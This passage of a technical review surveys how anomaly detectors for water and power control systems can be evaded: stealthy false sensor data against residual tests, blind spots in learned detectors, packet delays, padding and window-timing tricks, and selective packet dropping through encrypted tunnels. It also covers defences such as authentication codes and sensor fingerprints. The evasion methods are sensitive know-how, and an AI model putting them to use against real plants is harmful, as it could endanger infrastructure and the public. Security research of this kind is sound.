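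Better models also constrained the attacker more. In the same testbed, an attacker tried to push the water's pH below 5, which would damage the filter membranes. This took less than 3 minutes against a detector with a linear model and more than 5 minutes against the best nonlinear one. Given enough time, the attacker succeeded against every model, so the detector only delayed the damage. On data from the US water utility, a model that used two correlated signals left less room for undetected false readings than a model of one signal, if the attacker controlled only one of the two.

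Attacks on actuators were harder to hide than attacks on sensors. An attacker can choose a false reading exactly, but the effect of a false command also depends on events outside the attacker's control, such as customers switching on appliances. In simulations of a grid's frequency control, a controller that responded to accumulated error eventually cancelled the effect of a hidden actuator attack, but it gave no lasting protection against false sensor readings.

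The measure is most useful when harm grows with the residual. An error of the form a = Hc doesn't increase the residual, so lowering the threshold would not limit the harm. Urbina and colleagues acknowledge a similar case, in which an attacker who controls all sensors and actuators can drive a process anywhere while the residual stays at zero apart from noise.

### The same limit in learned detectors

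In the three-bus example, any three readings are a point in space, and the points with P12 + P23 = P13 form a plane. The length of the residual is the distance from the readings to that plane. Changing P13 alone moves the point off the plane, while changing P13 and P23 by the same amount moves it along the plane.

Full AC power flow is nonlinear, so the possible readings form a curved surface instead of a plane. Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, call this surface the measurement manifold and show that false readings on or near it can still pass the residual test, however the attacker produced them. The argument extends to autoencoders, which learn the shape of the surface from past data and use reconstruction error to measure distance from it.

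Xiao and Weng also reduced what the attacker must know about the grid. They generated false readings from historical measurements and the general form of the AC equations, without the particular grid's layout or line properties. An ordinary autoencoder would have been unreliable for this because, even if it reconstructs every real reading perfectly, changing the numbers in its narrow middle layer can produce readings that no grid could have. They therefore built the form of the equations into the neural network and tested it on simulated grids of 14 to 200 buses.

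Their result does not cover detectors that judge changes over time. *Cyber Security of Sensor Systems for State Sequence Estimation* (Fang, Blum and colleagues, 2025) describes the corresponding problem for sequences. A detector trained on all the paths a vehicle might take will accept any of them, so an attacker can replace the data for the real path with data for another valid one. The error can be as large as the distance between the two valid paths that are furthest apart. Fang and colleagues add a check that compares each sensor's reading with a prediction based on earlier readings. This check helps only if those readings were genuine.

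### Evidence per unit of harm

A learned detector may respond to every possible manipulation but only very weakly to the harmful ones. In October 2026, Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues proposed a measure of this weakness, the task-conditioned visibility margin, in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*. This margin is the least evidence that a manipulation must produce in the detector per unit of harm to a downstream decision. For example, another program might use the same data to decide whether a cooler needs repair.

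Let b list the changes that an attacker makes through the data sources under their control. For small changes, J b is the resulting change in the detector's residual, where the matrix J describes how strongly the detector responds to each change. The harm is u·b, where u describes how strongly the decision responds. The margin is

Γ = the minimum of ‖J b‖ over all b with u·b = 1

Residuals are scaled by their normal variation. If the detector responds at least a little to every direction of change, the minimum Γ has a closed form: 1/Γ² = uᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹u. If some harmful change leaves the residual constant to first order, Γ is zero, and Chebolu and colleagues call the detector first-order blind.

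Suppose the decision in the three-bus grid depends on the estimated load at bus 3. An attacker who controls only P13 has a margin of 0.58, because each unit they add to the estimate produces 0.58 units of residual. If the attacker also controls P23, the margin is zero, because they can change the estimate without producing any residual.

Chebolu and colleagues illustrate weak visibility with two directions of change. Suppose the detector's residual moves by 1 for each unit of change in sensor A but only by 0.1 for each unit in sensor B. The margin Γ is then 1 if the decision depends on A alone and 0.1 if it depends on B alone, although both decisions are equally sensitive to their sensor. If the decision depends on the sum of A and B, the formula gives 1/Γ² = 1 + 100, so Γ is just under 0.1, and the best attack makes 99% of its change through B.

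The changes that produce at most 1 unit of evidence form an ellipse, which extends 1 unit in the direction of A and 10 in the direction of B. The attacker looks for the point in the ellipse that does the most harm. If that point lies far out, the margin is small.

This geometry also explains why tests with random corruption can be misleading. Suppose the detector raises an alarm when the evidence exceeds 0.2. It then flags about 89% of changes to A and B that have a total length of 1 and a random direction, because most of them change A enough to trigger the alarm. But it never flags a change of 1 in B alone, which produces evidence of only 0.1.

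### Blind spots on a hydraulic rig

Chebolu and colleagues tested the margin on 2,205 recorded operating cycles of a laboratory hydraulic rig with 17 sensor channels. They summarised each channel with five statistics per cycle, including the mean and maximum, and trained models to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The simulated attacker could rescale and shift the readings of the chosen channels.

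Their main detector checked the eight combinations of features that varied least in normal data. It had a false-positive rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel. But it was first-order blind for 64.7% of the pairings of a task with a group of one to four channels.

Most of the groups contained three or four channels, while the random corruptions affected one, so the two percentages are not direct opposites. No single channel had an exact blind spot, and neither did any of the 43 two-channel groups in the attack tests. Checking only four combinations of features made at least 98.9% of the pairs blind, since an attacker with three channels can adjust six settings. Checking all 85 features left no blind pairs, though a pair that isn't blind can still have a very small margin.

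Margins varied greatly even when the detector and the channels stayed the same. The table gives results for one temperature channel and one vibration channel. Harm is the change an attack caused in the model's output, in standardised units.

| Task | Margin | Harm caused |
|---|---|---|
| Cooler | 0.000169 | 0.0008 |
| Pump | 0.00000231 | 0.0185 |
| Valve | 0.000000573 | 0.0794 |
| Accumulator | 0.000000371 | 0.1301 |

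An attack aimed at a particular task also did more harm than one that only followed the direction least visible to the detector. Depending on how the researchers divided the data, the targeted attack made the model report a healthier condition than the true one in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases, compared with 5.1% to 7.3% for the other attack. But it set off more alarms, a median of 49.2% compared with 36.5%, so it caused more undetected errors mainly when the changes were small.

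The attacker in these tests had white-box access, and the median harm was 0.155. When the researchers instead computed attacks on substitute models of the same design, the median harm ranged from 0.058 to 0.156.

### Choosing what to audit

A defender who can't verify every source could start with those that have the smallest margins. To test this, Chebolu and colleagues set aside 680 cases, each combining a group of channels, a task and a recorded state. In 94 of them, a search found an attack that produced a falsely reassuring prediction without an alarm. They counted how many of these failures an auditor would find by checking cases in different orders. The figures are medians over five splits of the data.

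| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Largest task gradient | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Smallest margin | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ten checks in margin order found four failures, and ten in random order found none. The difference is partly due to chance, because ten random cases would contain 1.4 failures on average. More importantly, the task gradient did as well as the margin, although it is a simpler score that measures only how strongly the prediction responds to the channels and ignores the detector. The two scores would give the same order if the detector responded equally to all changes. The margin adds an explanation by identifying the direction in which the detector is weak.

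The margin also describes only small changes around one operating state, and the researchers calculated it at the average cycle. Across all states and attacks on the rig, its correlation with actual harm was only −0.075. A small margin is therefore a reason to check a source, but it does not estimate the probability that an attack on that source would succeed. The recordings came from a rig in normal use or with worn components, and the researchers altered them afterwards, so no controller or operator could react as they would in a plant under attack.

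The approach also worked on two neural-network detectors on the same rig: GDN, which represents the sensors as a graph, and TranAD, which uses a transformer. Neither had an exact blind spot in 128 combinations of channels and tasks. But their margins ranged from 0.0029 to 1,138 for GDN and from 0.010 to 3,112 for TranAD, so some manipulations were hundreds of thousands of times less visible than others that did the same harm.

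Smaller margins were associated with more undetected errors in all four training runs, with rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.68. Attacks aimed at a task exposed 24 to 34 vulnerable combinations per run for GDN and 24 to 39 for TranAD. In the one run for which Chebolu and colleagues report a comparison, attacks that ignored the task exposed 12 for GDN and 19 for TranAD.

They also proved that adding an independent check can never reduce the margin, which parallels the rank condition for grids. In a separate test on crop data from five sources, a linear detector had harmful blind spots for 6 of the 31 possible groups of sources. Adding a direct check on fertiliser use reduced this to 2, and adding a check on the area planted removed both.

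## How can network traffic mislead a detector?

A network-based detector uses features such as the sender, number and timing of packets to infer which machine requested data from another, which one sent a command, and whether communication is normal. It may never use the reported sensor values, such as the level of a tank. An attacker can therefore mislead it by changing how and when messages travel, even if every sensor value in them is true.

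Industrial traffic is regular enough for such inferences because programmers give each PLC a fixed communication period, slightly longer than the worst delay they saw in testing (Mitra, Liu and colleagues, *ICS-Sniper*, 2023). Suppose a PLC exchanges four messages per cycle, each exchange takes 10 milliseconds, and the programmers allow another 10 for variation. The period is then 4 × 10 + 10 = 50 milliseconds. If the PLC finishes in 42 milliseconds, it waits 8 more before starting again. The same burst of messages recurs every 50 milliseconds until the process changes state, for example when a pump starts and the PLC needs one more value.

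### Forged and ambiguous messages

Modbus TCP, the version of Modbus that runs over ordinary computer networks, has no authentication, encryption or integrity protection (Galli, Gambigliani Zoccoli and colleagues, 2026, *Evading ML Network Intrusion Detection Systems for Modbus TCP with Problem-Space Perturbations*). Any machine with access to the network can forge a request or reply, or replay an old one.

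A detector that counts replies from the tank's PLC is therefore counting messages that carry the PLC's address, whoever sent them. Each Modbus message also carries a number that matches a reply to its request, but an intruder who can read the traffic can copy that number. A forged reply with the right form, length and timing gives the detector the same features as a genuine one. The lack of encryption does help the defender in one way, because the detector can read commands and values without a key.

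A detector can interpret even genuine packets differently from the device that receives them. Ptacek and Newsham described this problem in 1998, according to *Overlapping IPv4, IPv6, and TCP data* (2025). Networks split long messages into pieces, and the receiver puts them back together. If two pieces overlap and contain different data for the same position, some systems keep the data that arrived first and others keep what arrived last.

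Suppose two pieces of a command overlap at the tank's upper limit, which is 1.0 m in the first piece and 1.5 m in the second. A monitor that keeps the first value records a harmless command, while a PLC that keeps the second raises its limit to 1.5 m. As in a split view, the two machines end up with different commands, but here they received identical packets.

A monitor can avoid misreading overlapping data only by reassembling messages exactly as the receiving device does. Aubard, Mazel and colleagues (2025), in *Overlapping data in network protocols*, found that operating systems have changed their rules for handling overlaps over time, and that every monitor they tested was still vulnerable. Those monitors look for known attack patterns, but a learned detector that computes features from reassembled messages also depends on correct reassembly.

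### Changing numbers or changing packets

Many published evasion rates for network-based detectors come from experiments in which researchers altered the features that the detector's software had computed, not the packets themselves. They adjusted the feature values until the classifier's output changed to "normal", and counted that as a successful evasion. A real attacker rarely has access to those values. An intruder on the network can send, delay or alter packets, and the software then computes the features from them.

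Some combinations of feature values can't occur in any traffic. Suppose a detector uses one-minute windows, and a malicious window contains 60 packets with a mean gap of 1 second. Changing these values to 12 packets and a mean gap of 10 seconds might produce a "normal" verdict. But 12 packets with a mean gap of 10 seconds span 110 seconds, so they can't fit in the window.

Changes to real packets also have side effects. An attacker who lengthens messages to alter their average size also increases the number of bytes per second. The altered messages must still do what the attacker wants, and changing only the numbers that the detector analyses doesn't test whether they do.

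*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* checked whether the packet count, duration and gaps between packets in each window were arithmetically consistent. In two attacks that edited features directly, roughly 44% to 67% of the windows failed the check. This range is only a rough guide, because the check also rejected some windows that the researchers built by retiming recorded packets, and in a few categories it rejected them about as often.

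Galli and colleagues altered the packets themselves. They used recorded Modbus traffic from a simulated electrical substation and trained three classifiers: a decision tree, a random forest and a gradient-boosting model. The classifiers labelled flow records, each of which summarises the communication between two machines in more than 80 attributes. The training data contained 20 normal records for each malicious one.

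The attacker controls one machine and knows that a learned detector is present, but not which features it uses or what it outputs. The attacker can disguise malicious messages by delaying them, padding them with meaningless bytes, or both. The packets keep their order, requests still come before replies, and no message exceeds the protocol's maximum length. The table gives the range of recall across the three classifiers.

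| Change to malicious messages | Attacker outside the industrial network | Attacker at an operator station | Attacker at a field device |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.999–1.000 | 0.781–0.844 | 0.905–0.948 |
| Random delay | 0.998–1.000 | 0.208–0.292 | 0.158–0.256 |
| Longest possible delay | 0.996–0.999 | 0.183–0.271 | 0.000–0.020 |
| Padding on half of them | 0.372–0.520 | 0.362–0.702 | 0.357–0.409 |
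| Padding on all of them | 0.000–0.339 | 0.418–0.786 | 0.000–0.108 |
| Longest delay and full padding | 0.000–0.247 | 0.196–0.823 | 0.273–0.619 |

Recall fell below 0.5 in 31 of the 45 combinations of classifier, position and change. Delays worked only for attackers inside the industrial network. Galli and colleagues suggest that traffic from outside already varies in timing because it crosses several networks, so timing was less useful to the classifiers there.

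Combining delay and padding was often less effective than using only one of them. For an attacker at an operator station, the random forest had a recall of 0.830 without any changes, 0.216 with the longest delay, and 0.823 with delay and padding together. Perhaps these classifiers learned only which region of feature values the recorded attacks occupied, so one change could move a malicious record out of that region and a second could move it back in. Galli and colleagues suggest instead that the combined changes resembled ordinary variation, but this is less likely because it should have made the attack harder to detect.

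The researchers edited recorded traffic, so they did not test whether a controller would accept a padded message or respond to a late one.

### Delays as the attack itself

*Baiting AI* (Pasikhani, Gope and colleagues, 2026) examines delays that cause harm directly, unlike those in the Modbus study, which disguised an attack that did its harm in other ways. The attacker sits between a PLC and the equipment it controls, and holds back packets for a fraction of a second without changing their contents. If the command to close a valve arrives late, too much liquid enters the mixture. Repeated delays also make valves and pumps work harder and wear out sooner.

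The attacker uses two programs trained by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a numerical reward. One chooses when to delay packets and for how long, and the other chooses which packets to delay. The reward rises with the disturbance to the process and falls with the chance of detection. Pasikhani and colleagues trained the programs in a simulation and tested them on a physical testbed with two storage tanks, a mixing tank and industrial controllers.

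They tested a cautious version of the attack, called "low and slow", and a bolder one. When the attacker had partial knowledge of the detector, the cautious version could delay a packet by up to 150 milliseconds and the bolder one by up to 400. The next table gives the range of recall for five neural-network detectors against the cautious version. The last column gives their recall after adversarial training on examples of the attack.

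| Attacker's knowledge of the detector | Recall | Recall after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69–0.70 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Partial | 0.28–0.37 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Full | 0.001 or less | 0.05–0.07 |

The same detectors had a recall of 0.84 to 0.99 against random delays, so an attacker who knew nothing about the detector reduced recall much less than one with full knowledge. But precision fell to about 0.51, meaning that nearly half of the alarms were false.

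The cautious version made the process miss its target values by 3% on average and the bolder one by 9%. When the attacker had no knowledge, the detectors' recall was about 0.70 against both versions, so caution did almost nothing to help the attacker avoid detection. Pasikhani and colleagues expect such attacks to work best on mixing, dosing and filtration, where small delays can pass as normal variation. In fast motion control or safety systems, a delay of even a few milliseconds might stand out.

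These figures may be unreliable because two of the paper's F1 scores don't match the precision and recall printed beside them, and a table of training settings contains leftover chatbot text.

### Which window a packet falls in

A detector that analyses traffic in windows has a further weakness, because its features depend on where each window starts and ends. Suppose a detector counts packets in 10-second windows and raises an alarm if a window contains more than 15. An intruder sends 20 packets, one every quarter of a second, from 5.00 to 9.75 seconds. All 20 fall in the first window, so the detector raises an alarm.

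If the intruder sends the same packets 2.5 seconds later, they span 7.50 to 12.25 seconds. Ten now fall in the first window and ten in the second, so the detector raises no alarm. The packets' contents, order and spacing are unchanged.

*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (Ennaji, Benkhelifa and Kabachi, October 2026) calls this the Phantom State Attack because the detector reconstructs a state that never existed. The attacker controls only the timing of their own traffic and never tests it on the detector first. The paper cites an earlier attack that also evaded detection through timing alone. That attack, by Sharon and colleagues in 2022, learned the normal gaps between packets and imposed them on malicious traffic, with an average evasion rate of 99.99%. Unlike the Phantom State Attack, it needed a recording of the victim's normal traffic.

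The attack changes a packet's timing only if a small shift can move the packet across a window boundary. The shift can't exceed the usual variation in the gaps between packets in that flow (the series of packets between two programs), or a fixed cap of between 0.10 and 1.00 seconds. The attacker can therefore barely change the timing of packets in a strictly regular flow.

The researchers used two datasets of traffic from networked industrial and other devices, ToN-IoT and DataSense. They divided the traffic into non-overlapping 2-second windows and computed five features for each flow in each window: the number of packets, the number of bytes, the duration, and the mean and standard deviation of the gaps between packets. They then shifted the recorded packets in time and recomputed the features.

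The table gives the share of previously detected attack windows that escaped detection when the cap was 1.00 second. The multilayer perceptron is a simple neural network, and XGBoost combines many decision trees.

| Dataset and attack | Random forest | Multilayer perceptron | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToN-IoT, backdoor | 22% | 23% | 17% |
| ToN-IoT, ransomware | 6% | 41% | 6% |
| ToN-IoT, denial of service | 1% | 1% | 1% |
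| ToN-IoT, distributed denial of service | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, scanning | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, password guessing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| ToN-IoT, man in the middle | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DataSense, distributed denial of service | 87% | 96% | 85% |
| DataSense, denial of service | 79% | 91% | 81% |
| DataSense, brute force | 29% | 65% | 27% |
| DataSense, man in the middle | 25% | 53% | 26% |
| DataSense, reconnaissance | 6% | 61% | 7% |
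| DataSense, malware | 10% | 28% | 10% |
| DataSense, web attacks | 8% | 13% | 6% |

The effect occurs only when a flow extends over several windows, has packets close to a window boundary, and its features change enough to alter the detector's verdict. In five of the seven ToN-IoT categories, almost nothing escaped detection. The researchers excluded two further categories because too few flows had the required three packets. The man-in-the-middle results are each based on only about 16 flows.

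The highest evasion rates may also overstate how often the attack avoids an alarm. The denial-of-service attacks in DataSense are slow ones, which keep connections open with occasional packets instead of flooding the network, so moving one or two packets can empty a window. An empty window produces no record and is counted in the main results as a successful evasion. But its packets have moved to a neighbouring window, where the detector may still flag them and alert an operator.

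An attacker also has to know roughly where the windows begin. In the toy example, all 20 delayed packets fall between 5 and 15 seconds, so they would set off the alarm if the windows started at 5, 15 and 25 seconds instead of 0, 10 and 20. The paper describes one test in which the attacker assumes the wrong window length and starting point, and another in which the attacker can only delay packets, but it gives no figures for either. It is therefore unknown how much the attack depends on good guesses about the detector's windows.

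For comparison, the researchers ran an attack that repeatedly changed a window's features and queried the detector. On the backdoor traffic, it succeeded more often than the Phantom State Attack but needed 29,120 queries. Query totals for other ToN-IoT categories ranged from 10 to 328,870. A defender who logs queries would notice thousands of them. But the comparison is uneven because the query-based attack changed feature values directly and did not have to produce real traffic.

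Larger shifts also made the timing attack easier to detect. On the backdoor traffic, a check that compared actual with expected packet times missed 92% of the altered traffic when shifts were capped at 0.10 seconds, but 34% when the cap was 1.00 second. A check on the variation in gaps between packets missed more than 91% at every cap, partly because the attack is designed to stay within the variation that the check allows.

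### Overlapping windows

A defender could use overlapping windows. If a new 10-second window starts every 5 seconds, the second one runs from second 5 to second 15, so it contains all 20 packets of the delayed burst and triggers the alarm.

If windows last T seconds and a new one starts every s seconds, at least one window fully contains any burst of up to T − s seconds. Here T − s is 5 seconds, and the burst lasts 4.75. Changing the start time no longer helps the intruder, who has to spread the packets over a longer period instead. This slows the attack, which may or may not matter to the intruder. The defender has more windows to analyse and more opportunities for false alarms.

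*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* describes both overlapping and non-overlapping windows as vulnerable but tested only non-overlapping ones. Overlap doesn't solve every timing problem. In *Baiting AI*, each window shared 75% of its data with the next, according to the appendix, and well-chosen delays still reduced recall. Those delays changed the traffic and the process within the windows, so the position of the window boundaries hardly mattered.

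### What encryption gives a detector

Encryption with authentication would prevent an outsider from reading or forging Modbus messages. Plants that run their SCADA software in the cloud especially need it, because their messages cross the public internet. These plants commonly use a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted tunnel between the plant and the cloud.

UBC Science's *UBC researchers uncover new cyber threat to water and energy networks* (November 2026) announced that researchers at the University of British Columbia had disrupted models of such a plant without breaking the encryption. The attacker first has to compromise a router between the plant and the cloud, which exposes the size, direction and timing of the messages but not their contents. Each PLC repeats the same burst until its part of the process changes state, so a new pattern reveals the change. The attacker observes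 at least one full operating cycle, predicts when the important changes will come, and discards the packets that carry data around those moments.

Mitra and colleagues built two models of the SWaT water treatment testbed, one with software PLCs and one with real PLCs, and simulated the physical process in both. In the software model, dropping data for 14 minutes delayed the start of clean-water pumping by about 15 minutes. In another test, a valve stayed open for 9 minutes and 11 seconds after it should have closed. The dropped packets made up less than 5% of the packets exchanged in the operating cycle.

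The researchers ran eight detectors, some network-based and some process-based. The network-based ones received decrypted traffic, so encryption didn't hinder them. The table lists times from the start of each attack.

| Test | Length of attack | First network-based alert | First process-based alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software PLCs, delayed start | 840 s | 855 s | 868 s |
| Software PLCs, open valve | 840 s | 851 s | None related to the attack |
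| Real PLCs, stable network | 60 s | 143 s | 0.4 s |
| Real PLCs, 1% of packets lost | 60 s | 143 s | 0.4 s |
| Real PLCs, 1% lost, different periods | 420 s | about 515 s | 195 s |

No network-based detector raised an alert until the attack was over. These detectors compute something only when a packet arrives, so they had nothing to analyse while no packets arrived. The process-based detectors did better with real PLCs, where the system logged sensor values every second instead of every ten seconds.

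UBC Science states that the attack evaded the tested detectors while it was under way. This is too broad, because a process-based detector raised an alert within half a second in two of the five tests. Mitra and colleagues count a detection as successful only if both kinds of detector respond, because an operator can't tell from a process alert alone that the network is the cause. That standard is reasonable for choosing a remedy, but an operator would still have known that something was wrong.

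The tunnel protected the authenticity, integrity and confidentiality of the messages that arrived, but it could not guarantee that every message would arrive. While data were missing, the controllers acted on stale values. The receiver can detect such a gap from sequence numbers only once a later message gets through.

A timer with a deadline for each message could detect missing messages sooner. Mitra and colleagues consider this difficult in practice, because the timer would have to match each PLC's period and tolerate ordinary delays and losses. A simple connection test might not help either, because the attack drops only packets that look like plant data and could let the test packets through.

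Hiding the pattern is also hard. When the researchers ignored packet sizes, as if the VPN had padded every packet to the same length, they could still find the repeating pattern from timing alone in every setup without added packet loss. They suggest irregular timing or several internet routes as defences, though irregular timing could interfere with control of the plant. The attack relies on processes that run in batches with idle periods, and may fail against continuous ones.

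Encryption also restricts where a detector can work. A detector between the two ends of the tunnel has only the sizes and times of packets, much like the attacker at the router. To read commands and values, it needs the traffic before encryption or after decryption. Even then, it receives whatever entered the tunnel, including messages from a compromised operator station or field device inside the plant.

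## What can be verified about a reading, and by what means?

Each means of verification covers only part of the path from the process to the detector. Cryptography protects a reading between two devices that hold keys. Methods that use the sensor's hardware or the process itself cover earlier parts of the path but give weaker evidence.

### Authentication codes and signatures

A message authentication code (MAC) is a short tag that the sender computes from a message and a secret key. The receiver uses the same key to recompute the tag and checks that the two match. Suppose the tank's PLC sends "level 1.30 m" with a 128-bit tag. An intruder who changes the level to 1.20 m needs a new tag, and a random guess is right about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ tries. With a digital signature, the sender signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

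Digital signatures and message authentication codes (MACs) both establish authenticity and integrity, but a MAC identifies the sender less precisely when many devices share a key. In a digital substation, one device sends measurements to several others, and they all hold the same group key. A valid MAC then proves only that some member of the group wrote the message, so a compromised receiver could forge readings in the sender's name.

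Neither method proves that a message is current. Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security*, attacked GOOSE messages in a substation testbed, where a simulated protection device checked each message before using it. MACs blocked altered messages and a flood of 1,000 forged messages a second. But the device accepted a replayed message, because the unaltered message still had a valid tag. The replay failed once the device also checked the state and sequence numbers that every GOOSE message carries. The added rules could detect dropped messages but not restore the lost data.

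A receiver can use a message counter to check the order of messages but not how old they are. If an intruder holds back every message for ten minutes and then releases them in order, the counters will still be correct. To detect the delay, the receiver needs timestamps and a clock it can trust, or a deadline for the next message. GOOSE has such a deadline, and the receiver declares the connection failed if no message arrives in time.

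Protection starts at the device that computes the tag. If the PLC computes it, an intruder on the sensor's wiring can still feed the PLC a false level, which the PLC then authenticates. Where protection ends depends on the design. TLS protects a single connection between two machines. If a reading travels over three TLS connections, from the PLC to the SCADA server, then to the historian and then to the detector, an intruder in the SCADA server can change it before it is sent to the historian. If the PLC instead signs the reading itself and the historian stores the signature with it, the detector can check that the reading hasn't changed since the PLC signed it.

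### What the industrial standards provide

The IEC 62351 standards secure the power industry's communication protocols. According to *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026), they wrap older protocols in TLS and add authentication within the messages of particular protocols, for example when a device has to carry out a command. DNP3, which links control centres with remote stations, has a secure version that includes message authentication codes. *QUIC-TRIP* (2026) notes that IEEE C37.118, a protocol for monitoring grids over wide areas, offers few security options because its designers put the availability of measurements first.

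The message rate limits what these standards can require. Substations send current and voltage measurements as a stream called sampled values, commonly at 4,000 messages a second, or one every 250 microseconds. The fastest standard profile allows only 10.4 microseconds per message. Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues explain in *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication* (2026) that the 2007 edition of the relevant standard recommended RSA signatures, which take several milliseconds each to check. Because that is too slow, the 2020 edition recommends message authentication codes (MACs).

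Hussain and colleagues reduce the computation further by computing the MAC over only the sample counter and the measured values. The other fields stay constant in normal operation, so the receiver can check them against stored values. On a testbed with two machines, an optimised lightweight algorithm took about 90% less time than the standard HMAC.

OPC UA, a protocol for exchanging data between equipment from different manufacturers, relies on certificates, which are signed statements that a public key belongs to a particular application or device. The first exchange is hard to secure because a new device has no certificate yet and no basis for trusting anyone else's. *Security Analysis of Vendor Implementations of the OPC UA Protocol* (2021) describes a proposal to connect the new device physically to a certificate manager before it joins the network.

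### Why many plants still do without

Secure versions of common industrial protocols have existed since the early 2000s. Yet CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026), guidance from the US cybersecurity agency and its partners, states that most industrial networks run without authentication or encryption. Where equipment supports the secure versions, operators often disable them to simplify integration or keep older devices working.

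CISA asked operators in five sectors, including water and energy, why secure protocols are not more widely used. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises the answers. Upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did, sometimes with a licence fee on top. Certificates need continuous management, and it is often unclear whether the engineers who run the devices or the security staff who issue the certificates are responsible for it. Operators also worried that a device might discard a critical safety message because a certificate had expired.

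Part of the problem is that many operators assumed secure communication meant encrypting everything, which would hinder monitoring and troubleshooting. A plant can instead sign its messages without encrypting them, so a network-based detector can still read commands and values. CISA considers signing alone the safer choice, since an expired certificate need not stop communication.

Plants that can't replace old devices can put a gateway beside them to authenticate their traffic. The gateway protects data only from that point on, so if an intruder changes the reported tank level between the PLC and the gateway, the gateway authenticates the false value.

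Even a plant that has installed a secure protocol may have configured it badly. *Easing the Conscience with OPC UA* (2020) reports an internet scan that found 1,114 reachable OPC UA deployments, 92% of which had configuration faults. Communication security was switched off in 26%, and 25% relied on outdated cryptography such as the SHA-1 hash function. In some cases, hundreds of systems used the same certificate, so any system holding its private key could impersonate the others. These figures are six years old and cover only systems exposed to the internet, which may be worse configured than those on closed networks.

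### Replacing an algorithm in a device that lasts decades

A valid tag or signature is evidence only while the algorithm behind it is secure. In a joint statement of 5 December, the AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) disclosed that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards institute NIST, and the companies see no immediate threat to the public. They had planned to move their own systems to the new standards in several years, but now plan to do so in the first half of 2027.

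Few plants could keep to that schedule. In *Post-Quantum Considerations for Operational Technology* (2024), CISA expects industrial systems to be among the last to adopt the new post-quantum standards. Operators rarely patch these systems, and some need extensive safety tests after any change. Others lack the processing power for new algorithms, so their hardware must be replaced too. CISA advises buying equipment that can switch to new algorithms through an update.

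The two companies have not named the affected algorithms, so operators can't yet tell which of their devices depend on them. Using MACs doesn't entirely remove this uncertainty, because a substation's key server has to authenticate each device before it sends out the group key. Current installations typically do this with RSA or elliptic curves, both of which a sufficiently powerful quantum computer could break. Hussain and colleagues replace this authentication step with a post-quantum method and keep the fast MACs for the measurements. This would suit equipment with slow processors, because the demanding computation happens only when a device joins.

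### Identity from the chip

A physically unclonable function (PUF) is a circuit whose output depends on accidental manufacturing differences. The defender records the circuit's responses to a series of inputs, called challenges, then later repeats one of the challenges and checks that the response matches. A second chip of the same design would respond differently, so a match indicates that the original chip is present. To protect a reading, the sensor must also tie it to the chip, for example by deriving a MAC key from the response.

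Oun, Das and colleagues (2026), in *A PUF-Based Security Framework for Fault and Intrusion Detection*, tried a PUF on a simulated water tank with a working PLC. In a learning phase, the system stored pairs of tank levels and PUF responses. In operation, it made two checks:

- The PUF check looked for the current pair of level and response among the stored ones. It ran only when the level was within 2 units of a multiple of 20, which covers about a fifth of the range.
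- The time check compared the spread of the most recent readings with the largest spread recorded during learning.

The output was 1 for a passed PUF check plus 2 for a passed time check, so 3 meant that both had passed. Over 5.18 hours of normal operation, the system classified 286,209 of 286,281 samples correctly, or 99.97%. The researchers then injected three spikes, six faults that drove the reading to one end of its range, and three activations of a simulated hardware trojan, a hidden circuit in the sensor that subtracted a constant from the level reading. The trojan's last activation made the tank overflow. The system flagged all twelve events.

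However, the paper attributes all these alarms to the time check. During the faults, the output was 1, which in the paper's coding means the PUF check was still passing. A limit on how fast a reading may change needs no special hardware, and a trojan that introduced its error gradually could stay within that limit.

The PUF probably contributed so little because of its position. It was simulated, and it took the level from the PLC's memory, after the reading had already passed through the sensor and the wiring. A false level of 100 in that memory would presumably produce the same response as a true one. A PUF in the sensor's own chip could establish where the reading came from, but it would not expose a trojan that the manufacturer's supplier had built into the sensor.

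### Fingerprints from noise

Even when the level being measured is steady, a sensor's readings scatter around their average, and the pattern of that scatter differs slightly between sensors. *NoiSense* (2017) used this pattern as a fingerprint. The system subtracts the underlying level, computes time- and frequency-domain features of the remaining noise, and uses a learned classifier to identify the sensor that produced it.

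The study covered 44 sensors, 21 of them in working water treatment and distribution testbeds. *Challenges and Opportunities in CPS Security* (2020) describes a test in which researchers mounted 20 level sensors of the same model on top of the same tank, one after another, and the method identified every sensor.

The fingerprint originates in the sensor, so this method can reveal a swapped sensor or a device on the wiring that fabricates readings. It needs no keys or changes to the plant, and it works on old equipment. But it takes time. If the genuine sensor's noise has a standard deviation of 1.0 mm and a substitute's has 1.2 mm, 200 readings are enough to tell them apart, because an estimate of the standard deviation from that many readings is typically off by about 5%. At one reading a second, collecting them takes more than three minutes.

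A noise fingerprint is also easier to copy than a secret key, because everyone who receives the readings receives the noise. A replayed recording contains the genuine sensor's noise, and an intruder who subtracts 0.10 m from every level the sensor reports leaves the scatter around the average unchanged. Imitating the noise doesn't require much computing power either, since Krotofil's noise generator is only 400 bytes. The fingerprint is therefore some evidence of authenticity, but weak evidence of integrity and no evidence of freshness.

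### Physical watermarking

Both a replay with a copied fingerprint and a replay on the sensor's wiring could pass the checks described so far. Weerakkody, Ozel and colleagues argue that passive detection, in which the defender only analyses data, can fail against an intelligent attacker. In active detection, the defender changes the system to make such attacks visible.

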